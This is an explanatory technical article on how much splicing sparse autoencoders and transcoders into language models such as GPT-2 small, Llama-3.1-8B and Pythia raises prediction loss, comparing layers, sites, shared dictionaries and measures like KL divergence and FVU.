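# How the loss from spliced-in sparse autoencoders varies by layer, by site and by the number inserted

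## What does splicing a dictionary into a model mean, and how is the damage measured?

A language model's intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers that people can seldom interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's output by the computation inside it, train SAEs in the hope that each direction matches something recognisable, such as a language, a proper name or an apology. A transcoder also produces a sum of a few learned directions, but it imitates one of the model's own layers. Both are called dictionaries because each builds its output from a fixed stock of directions.

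Researchers splice a dictionary into a model by replacing a real activation with the dictionary's inexact copy of it as the model runs. To see how much the copy leaves out, they measure how much worse the model then predicts text. The damage depends on how deep in the model the splice is, which kind of activation it replaces, and how many dictionaries are spliced in at once. The damage matters to anyone who studies a model through a replacement model, a version in which dictionaries stand in for original layers, because a badly damaged replacement may reach its answers differently from the original.

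### Where a dictionary can go

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model on which much of this research runs, that vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 blocks in turn. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither layer overwrites the residual stream. Each computes a vector from it and adds that vector on:

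$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the block, and the formula omits the normalization steps that rescale vectors. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A dictionary can replace the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs at all three sites in every block of Google's Gemma 2 2B (26 blocks) and Gemma 2 9B (42 blocks). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used the same sites for the Gemma 3 family. In both releases, the MLP site comes after the layer's final normalization, so the reconstruction is added directly to the residual stream. The attention site comes before the layer's last matrix multiplication,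 so a reconstruction there must still pass through that matrix and a normalization before it is added.

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the effect of a splice depends on its site. A splice at an MLP output changes one term in the sum of layer outputs, and the rest of the sum reaches later layers unchanged. A splice in the residual stream replaces the whole sum so far with the dictionary's reconstruction, and later layers have no other copy of it.

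### What a dictionary computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces a code $f(x)$ of $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$ (from about 16,000 to about a million in Gemma Scope). Nearly all of these entries, which researchers call features or latents, are zero for any one token. The decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by a learned direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. The function $\sigma$ keeps the code sparse. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries, while a JumpReLU SAE, the type in both Gemma Scope releases, sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, usually along with a penalty on the number or size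 of the active features.

Whatever the SAE fails to capture is the error, so that every activation splits exactly in two:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

Splicing in an SAE therefore comes to the same thing as deleting $\varepsilon$ and letting the model carry on without it.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output $y$:

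$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

An SAE at the MLP output compresses the original MLP's result, so the MLP still has to run. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so its error $y-\hat{y}$ includes any failure to imitate the MLP's computation. Transcoders are useful for tracing circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an output. McDougall and colleagues explain that once attention patterns are fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear, so an analyst can work out how much one contributes to the other without analyzing an MLP in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) adds that the method separates the part of a connection that holds for every input from the part that depends on the particular text.

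Two variants come up often. A skip transcoder adds a learned linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output, which takes care of whatever the MLP does linearly and leaves the features to model the rest. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the design behind Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature takes its input at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over the codes $a^{\ell'}$ of every layer up to that point:

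$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

### The splice test

The test itself is simple, and every number in this literature depends on its details.

1. Run the unmodified model on text that played no part in training the dictionary. At each position, record the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The average is the cross-entropy, or clean loss, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token.
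2. Run the model again on the same text. At the chosen layer and site, compute the dictionary's output and put it in place of the real activation.
3. Let the rest of the forward pass run with the model's own weights. Every later layer now computes from the altered activation, and so does attention at later positions.
4. Average the new losses and subtract the clean loss.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, have a compact notation for this. If $CE(\phi)$ is the model's average loss with a function $\phi$ inserted at the site, and $\text{Id}$ is the function that changes nothing, then

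$$\text{loss increase} = CE(\hat{x} \circ f) - CE(\text{Id})$$

The same quantity is called "delta LM loss" in Gemma Scope, "delta cross-entropy" in OpenAI's work and "splice cost" in at least one recent paper. To splice in several dictionaries, called a stack, the experimenter repeats the second step at each chosen place. The total increase in loss may not equal the sum of the increases from splicing in each dictionary alone.

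The choice of text affects the result. Lieberum and colleagues ran 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluded special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, from the average. When they repeated the test on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, their SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics exercises and worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because the training data was mostly English. Context length may also matter, because reconstruction error in their SAEs starts near zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. This would make SAEs look better in tests on short passages, although the loss measurements were too noisy to show how closely the loss follows this pattern. Other groups do use short passages, such as the 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*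 (2026). Loss increases from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, even for the same model. Numerical precision seems to matter little, since Lieberum and colleagues saw a negligible change when they moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

### How large is a tenth of a nat?

Nats mean little to most readers, and perplexity helps. It is the exponential of the loss, and one can think of it as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model would be just as uncertain. An early set of public dictionaries gives a worked example. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a post from a research programme of winter 2023–24, released twelve SAEs of about 25,000 features each. The clean loss was about 3.3 nats, and with any one of the twelve spliced in it stayed below 3.6. Taking the upper end,

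$$e^{3.3} \approx 27, \qquad e^{3.6} \approx 37, \qquad e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$$

so a rise of 0.3 nats lifts perplexity by 35%. Put the other way round, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 26%, as a geometric average. The ratio depends only on the increase and not on the starting loss. An increase of 0.01 nats always means about 1% more perplexity, 0.1 nats about 10.5%, and a full nat 172%.

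Rounding makes small increases uncertain. The lowest spliced loss in that post is 3.32, which looks like an increase of 0.02, but the post gives the clean loss to only one decimal place, so the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.07.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports more precise measurements. It lists, to five decimals, the clean loss of nine models and the increase from splicing a standard SAE into each. The increases range from 0.080 nats for Gemma 2 9B to 0.238 for EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B, or about 8% to 27% more perplexity. GPT-2's loss rises by 0.081 nats from a clean loss of 3.96. That clean loss is well above the 3.3 in the earlier post, which is a good reason to compare increases rather than absolute losses.

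### Measures that catch other things

The loss increase depends only on the probabilities the model gives, with and without the splice, to the token that actually came next. A splice can improve predictions on some tokens and worsen them on others, and these effects partly cancel in the average. The average increase can even be negative, which doesn't mean that the SAE has captured the model perfectly. Lieberum and colleagues found that the loss on users' messages sometimes fell when they spliced SAEs from the base version of Gemma 2 9B into its chat version. Their explanation is that chat training never teaches a model to predict what users will write, so its predictions there can improve by accident.

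The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this. With $p$ for the original model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ for the distribution after the splice,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The loss increase averages the same logarithm, $\log(p/q)$, over the tokens in the text. The KL divergence averages it over all possible tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities, and cannot fall below zero. It is the better measure of whether the spliced model still behaves like the original, as opposed to whether it still predicts text well. Averaging KL over layers hides which layers have the largest divergence. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), for example, defines a KL score for each layer and then takes the mean over all layers.

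Top-token agreement, the share of cases in which the two models rank the same token first, is a cruder measure. If the top token's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5, agreement does not change, but the loss on that token, if it is the right one, rises by 0.59 nats. The choice of prompts also affects the figure a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement for their largest CLT in an 18-layer model with all its MLPs replaced, but they counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out easy tokens that would have raised the score.

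A different kind of measure stays at the splice and ignores the output. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. For a transcoder, $y$ takes the place of $x$. FVU is cheap to compute but treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not later layers make any use of the part that went missing. Within one place it can still be a good guide. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI paper, found a clean power law between reconstruction error and loss increase when they held sparsity fixed and varied only the size of the SAE. The relation broke down when they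 changed the number of active features after training. It gives no licence to convert FVU into nats at another layer or site.

L0 is the average number of features active per token. It measures sparsity rather than damage, but a damage figure can't be interpreted without it, because an SAE that is allowed more active features generally reconstructs better. A fair comparison of two dictionaries holds L0 fixed, or plots loss increase against L0 for a range of settings as both Gemma Scope papers do. The number of features in the dictionary also matters. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token and still be uninformative. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

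### The trouble with "percent of loss recovered"

Many papers give a percentage in place of the raw increase. They run the model a third time with the activation set to zero, an ablation, and divide:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE(\text{splice}) - CE(\text{clean})}{CE(\text{zero}) - CE(\text{clean})}$$

The denominator is the increase in loss caused by ablation, which depends on where the ablation is done. Ablating the residual stream ruins the model, whereas ablating a single MLP or attention output often does modest harm. In a hypothetical example, a splice that raises the loss by 0.1 nats scores 99% if ablation raises it by 10 nats, but 50% if ablation raises it by 0.2 nats.

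The percentage of loss recovered can make the damage look small. Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into the residual stream of GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the spliced model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The percentage is still common; *SAEBench* defines it as a standard fidelity score, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* relies on it throughout. It works for ranking SAEs at one layer and site of one model, where the denominator is the same, but comparisons across layers or sites need the raw increase in loss, in nats.

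## How does the loss increase change from early to late layers?

Splicing a single dictionary into the residual stream generally increases the loss more at later layers. In GPT-2 small, the increase grows from about 0.02 nats at the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first block) to 0.27 at the input of the last block. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it is about three times as large three quarters of the way through the model as it is one quarter of the way through. However, the number of active features often changes with depth too, which makes the raw loss increases hard to compare across layers.

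Most of the layer-by-layer numbers come from two suites from 2024. Joseph Bloom trained the twelve GPT-2 dictionaries in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one for the input of each block. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, at two widths for each of four positions in all 32 layers. They measured the residual stream after each block and numbered the layers from zero, so their layers 7, 15 and 23 are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model.

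| Model | Layer | Features in the dictionary | L0 | Variance unexplained | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 (embeddings) | 25,000 | 12 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 25,000 | 15 | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small | 2 | 25,000 | 19 | 1.9% | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 25,000 | 26 | 3.0% | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 25,000 | 33 | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 small | 5 | 25,000 | 44 | 5.1% | 0.15 |
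| GPT-2 small | 6 | 25,000 | 50 | 6.1% | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 | 25,000 | 57 | 6.9% | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 25,000 | 65 | 7.4% | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 25,000 | 71 | 8.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 25,000 | 54 | 8.9% | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small | 11 | 25,000 | 59 | 6.7% | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 to about 150 | 29–36% | 0.09–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 to about 150 | 27–32% | 0.16–0.28 |
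| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 32,000 and 128,000 | 50 to about 150 | 24–32% | 0.30–0.54 |

The GPT-2 increases are the spliced losses minus the clean loss of 3.3. The Llama rows are approximate ranges from charts. Each row covers four dictionaries, a narrow and a wide one of each of two types: TopK, with L0 fixed at 50, and an older type with a sparsity penalty and a higher L0. The unexplained variance can't be compared between the two models, because He and colleagues divide the error by the activation's squared length without subtracting the mean.

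### What the GPT-2 numbers can bear

GPT-2's loss increase grows over the first few layers, stays level from about layer 4 to layer 9, and grows again over the last two. Rounding in the clean loss shifts all twelve increases by the same amount, so it doesn't affect this pattern. Noise is a bigger concern, because Bloom suspected at one point that the published losses came from a very small batch at the end of training. He then evaluated some of the dictionaries more thoroughly and still found low losses, but the bump at layer 3 may well be noise.

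The profile also holds only for short passages. Another researcher tried to reproduce the results at layers 1 and 7 and got far higher losses, especially at layer 1, because he or she used texts longer than the 128 tokens on which Bloom had trained and tested. When the passages were cut to 128 tokens, the two sets of results agreed. Commenters on the post suspected that the problem came from training only on short sequences, combined with GPT-2's position embeddings, which are separate learned vectors for each place in the text. A similar test on a dictionary for the small model Pythia-70m did not show the same jump in loss. The very small loss increases at GPT-2's early layers are therefore a poor guide to how these dictionaries perform on ordinary documents, which are often longer than 128 tokens.

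He et al. found that their dictionaries degraded less on long texts. They trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested their layer-15 dictionaries on documents of 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

One commenter on Bloom's post compared a loss increase of 0.3 nats with the gap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B on the Pile. By that comparison, splicing one autoencoder into a late layer would do about as much harm as shrinking a model to a seventh of its size. A second participant guessed that something like this was true but cautioned that the two loss figures came from different text and different tokenizers. The average may also hide variation between samples. Another commenter recalled an earlier experiment on one layer of GPT-2 small in which most samples were hardly affected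 and a long tail did much worse.

### A fixed penalty lets L0 drift

L0 in the GPT-2 suite rises about sixfold between the embeddings and layer 9. (The post's summary gives 5 features per token for the first layer, but its table gives 12.) Between layers 4 and 9, the loss increase barely changes while L0 more than doubles, from 33 to 71. A dictionary limited to 33 active features per token at layer 9 would probably have increased the loss more than the one Bloom trained, so the loss increase might have risen across these layers if L0 had stayed constant. At layer 10, L0 drops to 54 just as the loss jumps, and some of the jump may come from the lower L0.

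L0 drifted because Bloom fixed the sparsity penalty and let the number of active features settle where it would. Most dictionaries of this type minimize a sum of two terms,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where $S(f)$ is either the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty, which Bloom used) or the count of active features (an L0 penalty, which Gemma Scope used), and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them. Keeping $\lambda$ the same at every layer sounds like equal treatment. It isn't, because the first term depends on how long the activation vectors are. Suppose a late layer's activations looked just like an early layer's but were $\alpha$ times as long. The squared error would grow by $\alpha^2$, the L1 penalty by only $\alpha$, and the count of active features not at all. The same $\lambda$ would then be a weaker restraint at the late layer, and the dictionary would use more features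 there.

Residual vectors get longer with depth. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues confirmed this for the models they studied in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), and Lieberum and colleagues report that raw lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

Whether this explains the drift in GPT-2 depends on a detail of the training code, and people read it in three ways:

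- Georg Lang, whom Bloom credits with the observation, argued as above that the penalty was effectively weaker in later layers.
- A commenter thought the code divided the squared error by the variance of the activation. The error term would then stop growing with length while the L1 penalty continued to grow, so the restraint would be stronger in later layers.
- Another commenter quoted a line that divides by the length of the centred activation. Error and penalty would then both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and length would make no difference.

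If the quoted line is what ran, L0 rises mainly because of what the later activations contain rather than their length.

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each layer and site by a constant so that their mean squared length was one, which makes a given $\lambda$ mean roughly the same thing everywhere. But L0 can still differ between layers at the same $\lambda$. Under an L0 penalty, an extra active feature lowers the training loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, for example, a feature has to account for more than a thousandth of the average squared length. If 20 features do so for a typical token at an early layer and 80 do at a later one, L0 will be 20 at the first and 80 at the second.

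They therefore trained several dictionaries at each place with different values of $\lambda$, so that anyone can compare two layers at the same L0. Gemma Scope 2 also reports results over a range of L0, so each suite has a different residual-stream profile for each L0. Someone who downloads one dictionary per layer without checking L0 will get a mixture of these profiles.

Differences in dictionary width can also distort comparisons between layers. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with dictionaries of about 16,000 features, and also with a larger size, about 65,000 features for 2B and 131,000 for 9B. Its million-feature dictionaries exist only at layers 5, 12 and 19 of 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of 9B, and they were trained on four times as much text as the 16,000-feature ones. A profile of loss increase that used the best dictionary available at each layer would dip at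 those three layers in each model because of the dictionaries' width and extra training rather than the layers' depth.

### Does the rise survive when L0 is fixed?

TopK dictionaries allow a cleaner test because they set the number of active features directly. He et al. rescaled the activations to a common length, then trained their dictionaries with exactly 50 active features at every layer, after a warm-up in which the number fell gradually from the full width of the model. They then replaced the fixed count with a threshold that lets through 50 features on average, which hardly changed the results.

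The loss increase still rises with depth. Across the four dictionaries, it ranges from roughly 0.09 to 0.21 nats at layer 7, 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15, and 0.30 to 0.54 at layer 23. Even the best dictionary at layer 23 increases the loss more than the worst at layer 15. The ranges include the older dictionaries, whose L0 did vary, but this doesn't support L0 as the cause of the rise, because the TopK dictionaries matched or beat them at all three layers with about a third as many active features. He et al. give one exact figure, 0.162 nats for the wide TopK dictionary at layer 15.

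The Llama results are evidence against poor reconstruction as the reason the loss increases more at later layers. Using the same L0 at every layer could bias the comparison against later layers if they carry more information per token, since 50 features might be enough at layer 7 but too few at layer 23. But unexplained variance ranges from 29% to 36% at layer 7 and from 24% to 32% at layer 23, so the late dictionaries reconstruct slightly better by this measure and still increase the loss about three times as much.

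The GPT-2 dictionaries at layers 7 and 11 happen to be closely matched, so they provide a second check. They have the same width, almost the same L0 (57 and 59) and almost the same unexplained variance (6.9% and 6.7%), and every feature in both was in use. Yet the spliced loss is 3.45 at layer 7 and 3.57 at layer 11. The 0.12-nat difference means about 13% more perplexity, and the rounding of the clean loss doesn't affect it because it compares two spliced losses directly. This is only one pair of layers, from an evaluation with a known noise problem. But it agrees with the Llama result, in a much smaller model with a different kind of dictionary, and together they are fair evidence that a reconstruction error of a given relative size increases the loss more late in the model than early.

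Dead features, which never activate, can't explain the rise either. In GPT-2, about 80% of the features at layers 0 to 2 were in use, compared with nearly all of them from layer 4 on. The later dictionaries therefore had more working features but still increased the loss more.

The evidence supports only one pattern well, which is a rise in the loss increase from early to late layers. Neither model has a peak in the middle. GPT-2 is flat there, and the increase at Llama's middle layer is between those at the other two layers. GPT-2 shows no fall towards the end, although its last splice comes before the last block has run. Its plateau may be due to the drift in L0, and does not recur in Llama, where the increase roughly doubles between the middle of the model and the three-quarter point.

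The direction of the change across layers generalizes better than the sizes of the loss increases. When He and colleagues moved the wide layer-15 dictionary from the base version of Llama to the instruction-tuned version and tested it on chat conversations, the loss increase fell from 0.162 to 0.090 with L0 unchanged. They suggested that the chat task was more robust to the disturbance, and did not conclude that the dictionary suited the tuned model better. Changing the model version and text nearly halved the loss increase at one depth, so a difference of that size between layers of two separate suites is weak evidence about the effect of depth.

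### The last layer is a special case

Some researchers leave out the residual stream after the final block because it behaves differently. Lawson and colleagues omitted it from their comparison of dictionaries across layers, reasoning that by then the vector represents only the model's prediction of the next token and no longer holds intermediate results for later blocks. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, also omitted it because its reconstruction errors followed a consistently different pattern. They concluded that it needs its own dictionary.

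In Llama, only the final layer's dictionaries got significantly worse on the instruction-tuned model; those for the other 31 layers transferred well. Lawson and colleagues found that wider dictionaries generally lowered the loss increase, except for activations from the last layer. They attributed the matching rise in that layer's reconstruction error to fluctuations in the number of dead features.

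An average over layers can therefore change considerably depending on whether it includes the last one. The rise over GPT-2's last two entries is separate from this last-layer effect, because Bloom's layer 11 is the input to the twelfth block and his suite has no dictionary for that block's output.

### One dictionary for several layers

Training a separate dictionary at every layer takes a lot of compute and makes features hard to match between layers. Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single dictionary for the whole residual stream, which they call a multi-layer SAE. It has the standard design and takes one activation vector at a time, but it is trained on vectors from every layer. They standardized the inputs and trained on FVU instead of raw squared error so that the long vectors of late layers wouldn't dominate. Each vector gets 32 active features, so L0 and the dictionary are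 the same at every layer.

The comparison between the multi-layer SAE and ordinary single-layer dictionaries covers three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each model, a dictionary was trained at every layer with the same settings and then tested at the other layers as well. As expected, each dictionary did best at the layer it was trained on. The multi-layer SAE did about as well at that layer, and its performance varied much less across layers than that of any single-layer dictionary. Sharing one dictionary across layers seems to reduce performance only slightly, at least in small models.

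Averaged over layers, the shared dictionary raises the loss by 0.565 nats in Pythia-70M and by 0.40 to 0.49 nats in the four larger Pythia models, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters. The averages vary far more across other model families, from 0.347 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.759 for GPT-2 small and 1.483 for Gemma 2 2B. Lawson and colleagues saw that the Gemma dictionary was improving slowly and trained it on about two and a half times as much text as the others, but its loss increase stayed high.

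GPT-2's loss increase of 0.759 is much higher than the average of about 0.14 for Bloom's twelve dictionaries. Sharing is unlikely to be the main reason, given the Pythia results. Bloom's dictionaries averaged 42 active features, compared with 32 for Lawson and colleagues, and the two groups used different text. They also covered different parts of the model. Bloom started with the embeddings, where the loss increase is close to zero, and stopped before the final block, while Lawson and colleagues skipped the embeddings and included the final block's output. Changing the end points could change the average a lot even if the dictionaries were equally good.

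These averages give another reason not to judge damage by reconstruction error. Llama 3.2 3B has the highest FVU of the eight models, at 0.299, and the smallest loss increase. FVU and loss can also move in opposite directions within a single model, as a test with a tuned lens showed. A tuned lens is a learned linear map, plus a constant, that translates a layer's activations into the form they take at the final layer. Lawson and colleagues applied it before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder, hoping to make the layers more alike. FVU fell in all three Pythia models they tried. The loss increase also fell in the 70-million-parameter model (0.565 to 0.274) and the 160-million one (0.432 to −0.080), but it doubled in the 410-million one (0.414 to 0.827). In the smallest model the KL divergence did not fall along with the loss, so the lower loss there doesn't show that the spliced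 model had moved closer to the original.

Ghilardi and colleagues trained one dictionary for each group of similar layers. To form the groups, they measured the angle between the residual activations of every pair of layers on 10 million tokens, then merged the closest layers step by step. They took the largest angular distance within each group, averaged it over the groups, and chose the smallest number of groups that kept this average below 0.2. They trained each dictionary on a billion activations drawn at random from the layers in its group. In an earlier draft, when they divided Pythia-160M into two groups, the split fell between layers 7 and 8.

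The two versions of their work also control sparsity differently. In the draft, they used the same sparsity penalty for every dictionary and did not normalize the activations, so L0 (the number of active features) could vary. The later version normalizes the activations and fixes L0 at 128. Its results, which leave out the last layer, compare three ways of using the same amount of training compute. The figures are increases in loss as a percentage of the clean loss, so 6% on a clean loss of 3 nats would be 0.18 nats.

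| Training method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per group of similar layers | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
| One dictionary per group, groups evenly spaced | 5.40% | 6.01% | 6.63% |
| A smaller dictionary for every layer | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |

In all three models, sharing a dictionary across a group of layers worked better than giving each layer a smaller one. Compared with full-sized dictionaries at every layer, which take up to twice as much compute to train, the shared dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less well but had a comparable effect on the loss. Choosing the groups carefully always gave the lowest FVU, but evenly spaced groups did less damage to the smallest model's predictions and came within 0.2 percentage points in the other two. Neighbouring layers are evidently similar enough for one dictionary to serve several, even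 where the loss increase from splicing it in differs between them.

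## Why does the same reconstruction error cost more at some depths than at others?

Reconstruction errors of the same size can raise the loss by very different amounts, because the later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. Experiments on GPT-2 small support this directly. It is less clear why errors late in the model raise the loss more. Researchers have tested one possible cause, a handful of very large activations, and found that these distort FVU much more than they affect the loss. The other proposed causes have only indirect support: growth of the residual stream, richer content in the middle layers and closeness to the output.

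### What a small error does to the loss

Splicing moves the activation from $x$ to $\hat{x} = x + e$, where $e$ is the part the dictionary missed, with its sign reversed. Let $L(x)$ be the loss as a function of the activation at the splice point, with the rest of the model fixed. Now go from $x$ to $x+e$ in a straight line and follow the loss $\phi(t) = L(x + te)$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At the start, its slope is $g^\top e$ and its second derivative is $e^\top H e$. Here $g$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of $x$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Taylor's formula then gives

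$$L(x+e) - L(x) \;\approx\; g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

The linear term can be positive or negative, which is one reason a splice sometimes lowers the loss. Over many tokens it partly cancels, unless the errors tend to line up with the gradient. The quadratic term grows with the square of the error's length, so an error twice as long makes this term four times as large.

To separate size from direction, let $\kappa = e^\top H e / \|e\|^2$ be the curvature along the error, and let $V$ be the variance of the activation at that layer. The mean squared error is then $\text{FVU} \times V$. If the linear term averages out and $\kappa$ is similar for all tokens,

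$$\text{loss increase} \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa \, V \cdot \text{FVU}$$

Two layers with the same FVU can therefore differ in $V$, which sets the absolute size of the error, or in $\kappa$, which depends on both the model and the direction of the error. If the curvature were 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, an error of the same length would raise the loss a hundred times as much along the first.

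*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log on Pythia models, uses the linear term to explain how a good reconstruction can still harm predictions. Training on squared error favours the directions in which activations vary most, but the loss may depend on others.

### Real errors are often too large for the formula

The approximation holds only if the slope and curvature at $x$ still describe the loss at $x+e$. The Llama dictionaries leave 24% to 36% of the squared length unexplained, so the typical error is about half as long as the activation. An error that large can change attention patterns and make the higher-order terms matter.

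The Pythia log allows a rough check. In the middle of Pythia-70M, allowing 64 active features instead of 8 cut FVU from 19.0% to 7.8%, a factor of 2.4. The loss increase, as a share of the clean loss, fell from 62.8% to 16.4%, a factor of 3.8. With a fixed $\kappa$, both would have fallen by the same factor. Either the larger errors were too large for the formula to hold, or the extra features first removed the parts of the error that raised the loss most. A cleaner check would splice in $x + te$ for several values of $t$ and see whether the loss follows a parabola.

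The formula is still useful for classifying explanations, but it can't predict the loss increase from a measured FVU. None of the studies discussed here measured $H$ along a dictionary's errors at different depths.

### Training on the output instead of the activation

If dictionaries spend features on directions that hardly affect the output, training them on the output should help. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried this on GPT-2 small. They spliced SAEs into the residual stream at the inputs to layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero, and compared three kinds of training:

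- A local SAE minimizes the squared error of the activation, as usual.
- An end-to-end SAE ignores that error and minimizes the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the spliced model's.
- A downstream SAE minimizes the KL divergence plus the squared errors that the splice causes at all later layers.

All three also have an L1 penalty on the feature values. Each dictionary started with 46,080 features, and the clean loss was 3.139 nats. The table compares runs with similar L0 within each layer.

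| Layer | Local: L0 | Local: loss increase | End-to-end: L0 | End-to-end: loss increase | Downstream: L0 | Downstream: loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 0.101 | 18.6 | 0.043 | 17.9 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 42.8 | 0.228 | 39.7 | 0.099 | 36.8 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 | 62.3 | 0.131 | 70.2 | 0.144 |

Training the SAEs end to end, on the model's output, cut the loss increase by more than half at layers 2 and 6 and by about a third at layer 10. A bigger local dictionary or more training data did not close the gap at layer 6. The local SAEs had evidently used much of their capacity on parts of the activation that have little effect on predictions. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, though.

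L0 differs between the rows, so they don't isolate the effect of depth. Braun and colleagues also trained local SAEs with about 70 active features at all three layers. These raise the loss by 0.016 nats at layer 2 (L0 of 73.5), about 0.14 at layer 6 (69.4) and 0.202 at layer 10 (74.9), so the increase grows about twelvefold from layer 2 to layer 10. This comparison is better matched than Bloom's GPT-2 suite allows.

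The added loss also grows with depth when SAEs are trained end to end. These SAEs increase the loss by 0.020 nats at layer 2 with 33 active features, 0.099 at layer 6 with 40, and 0.131 at layer 10 with 62. The later SAEs add more loss even though they have more active features. Wasted capacity therefore explains part of the added loss at every depth, but not why it grows with depth.

At layer 10, an error along the direction in which activations vary most adds a lot to FVU but almost nothing to the loss. Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component along this direction with the component from another text, at every position except the first. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance. The local SAE reproduced the direction faithfully and had a cluster of 593 features pointing away from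 it, while the downstream SAE reproduced it poorly and had only two features in that cluster.

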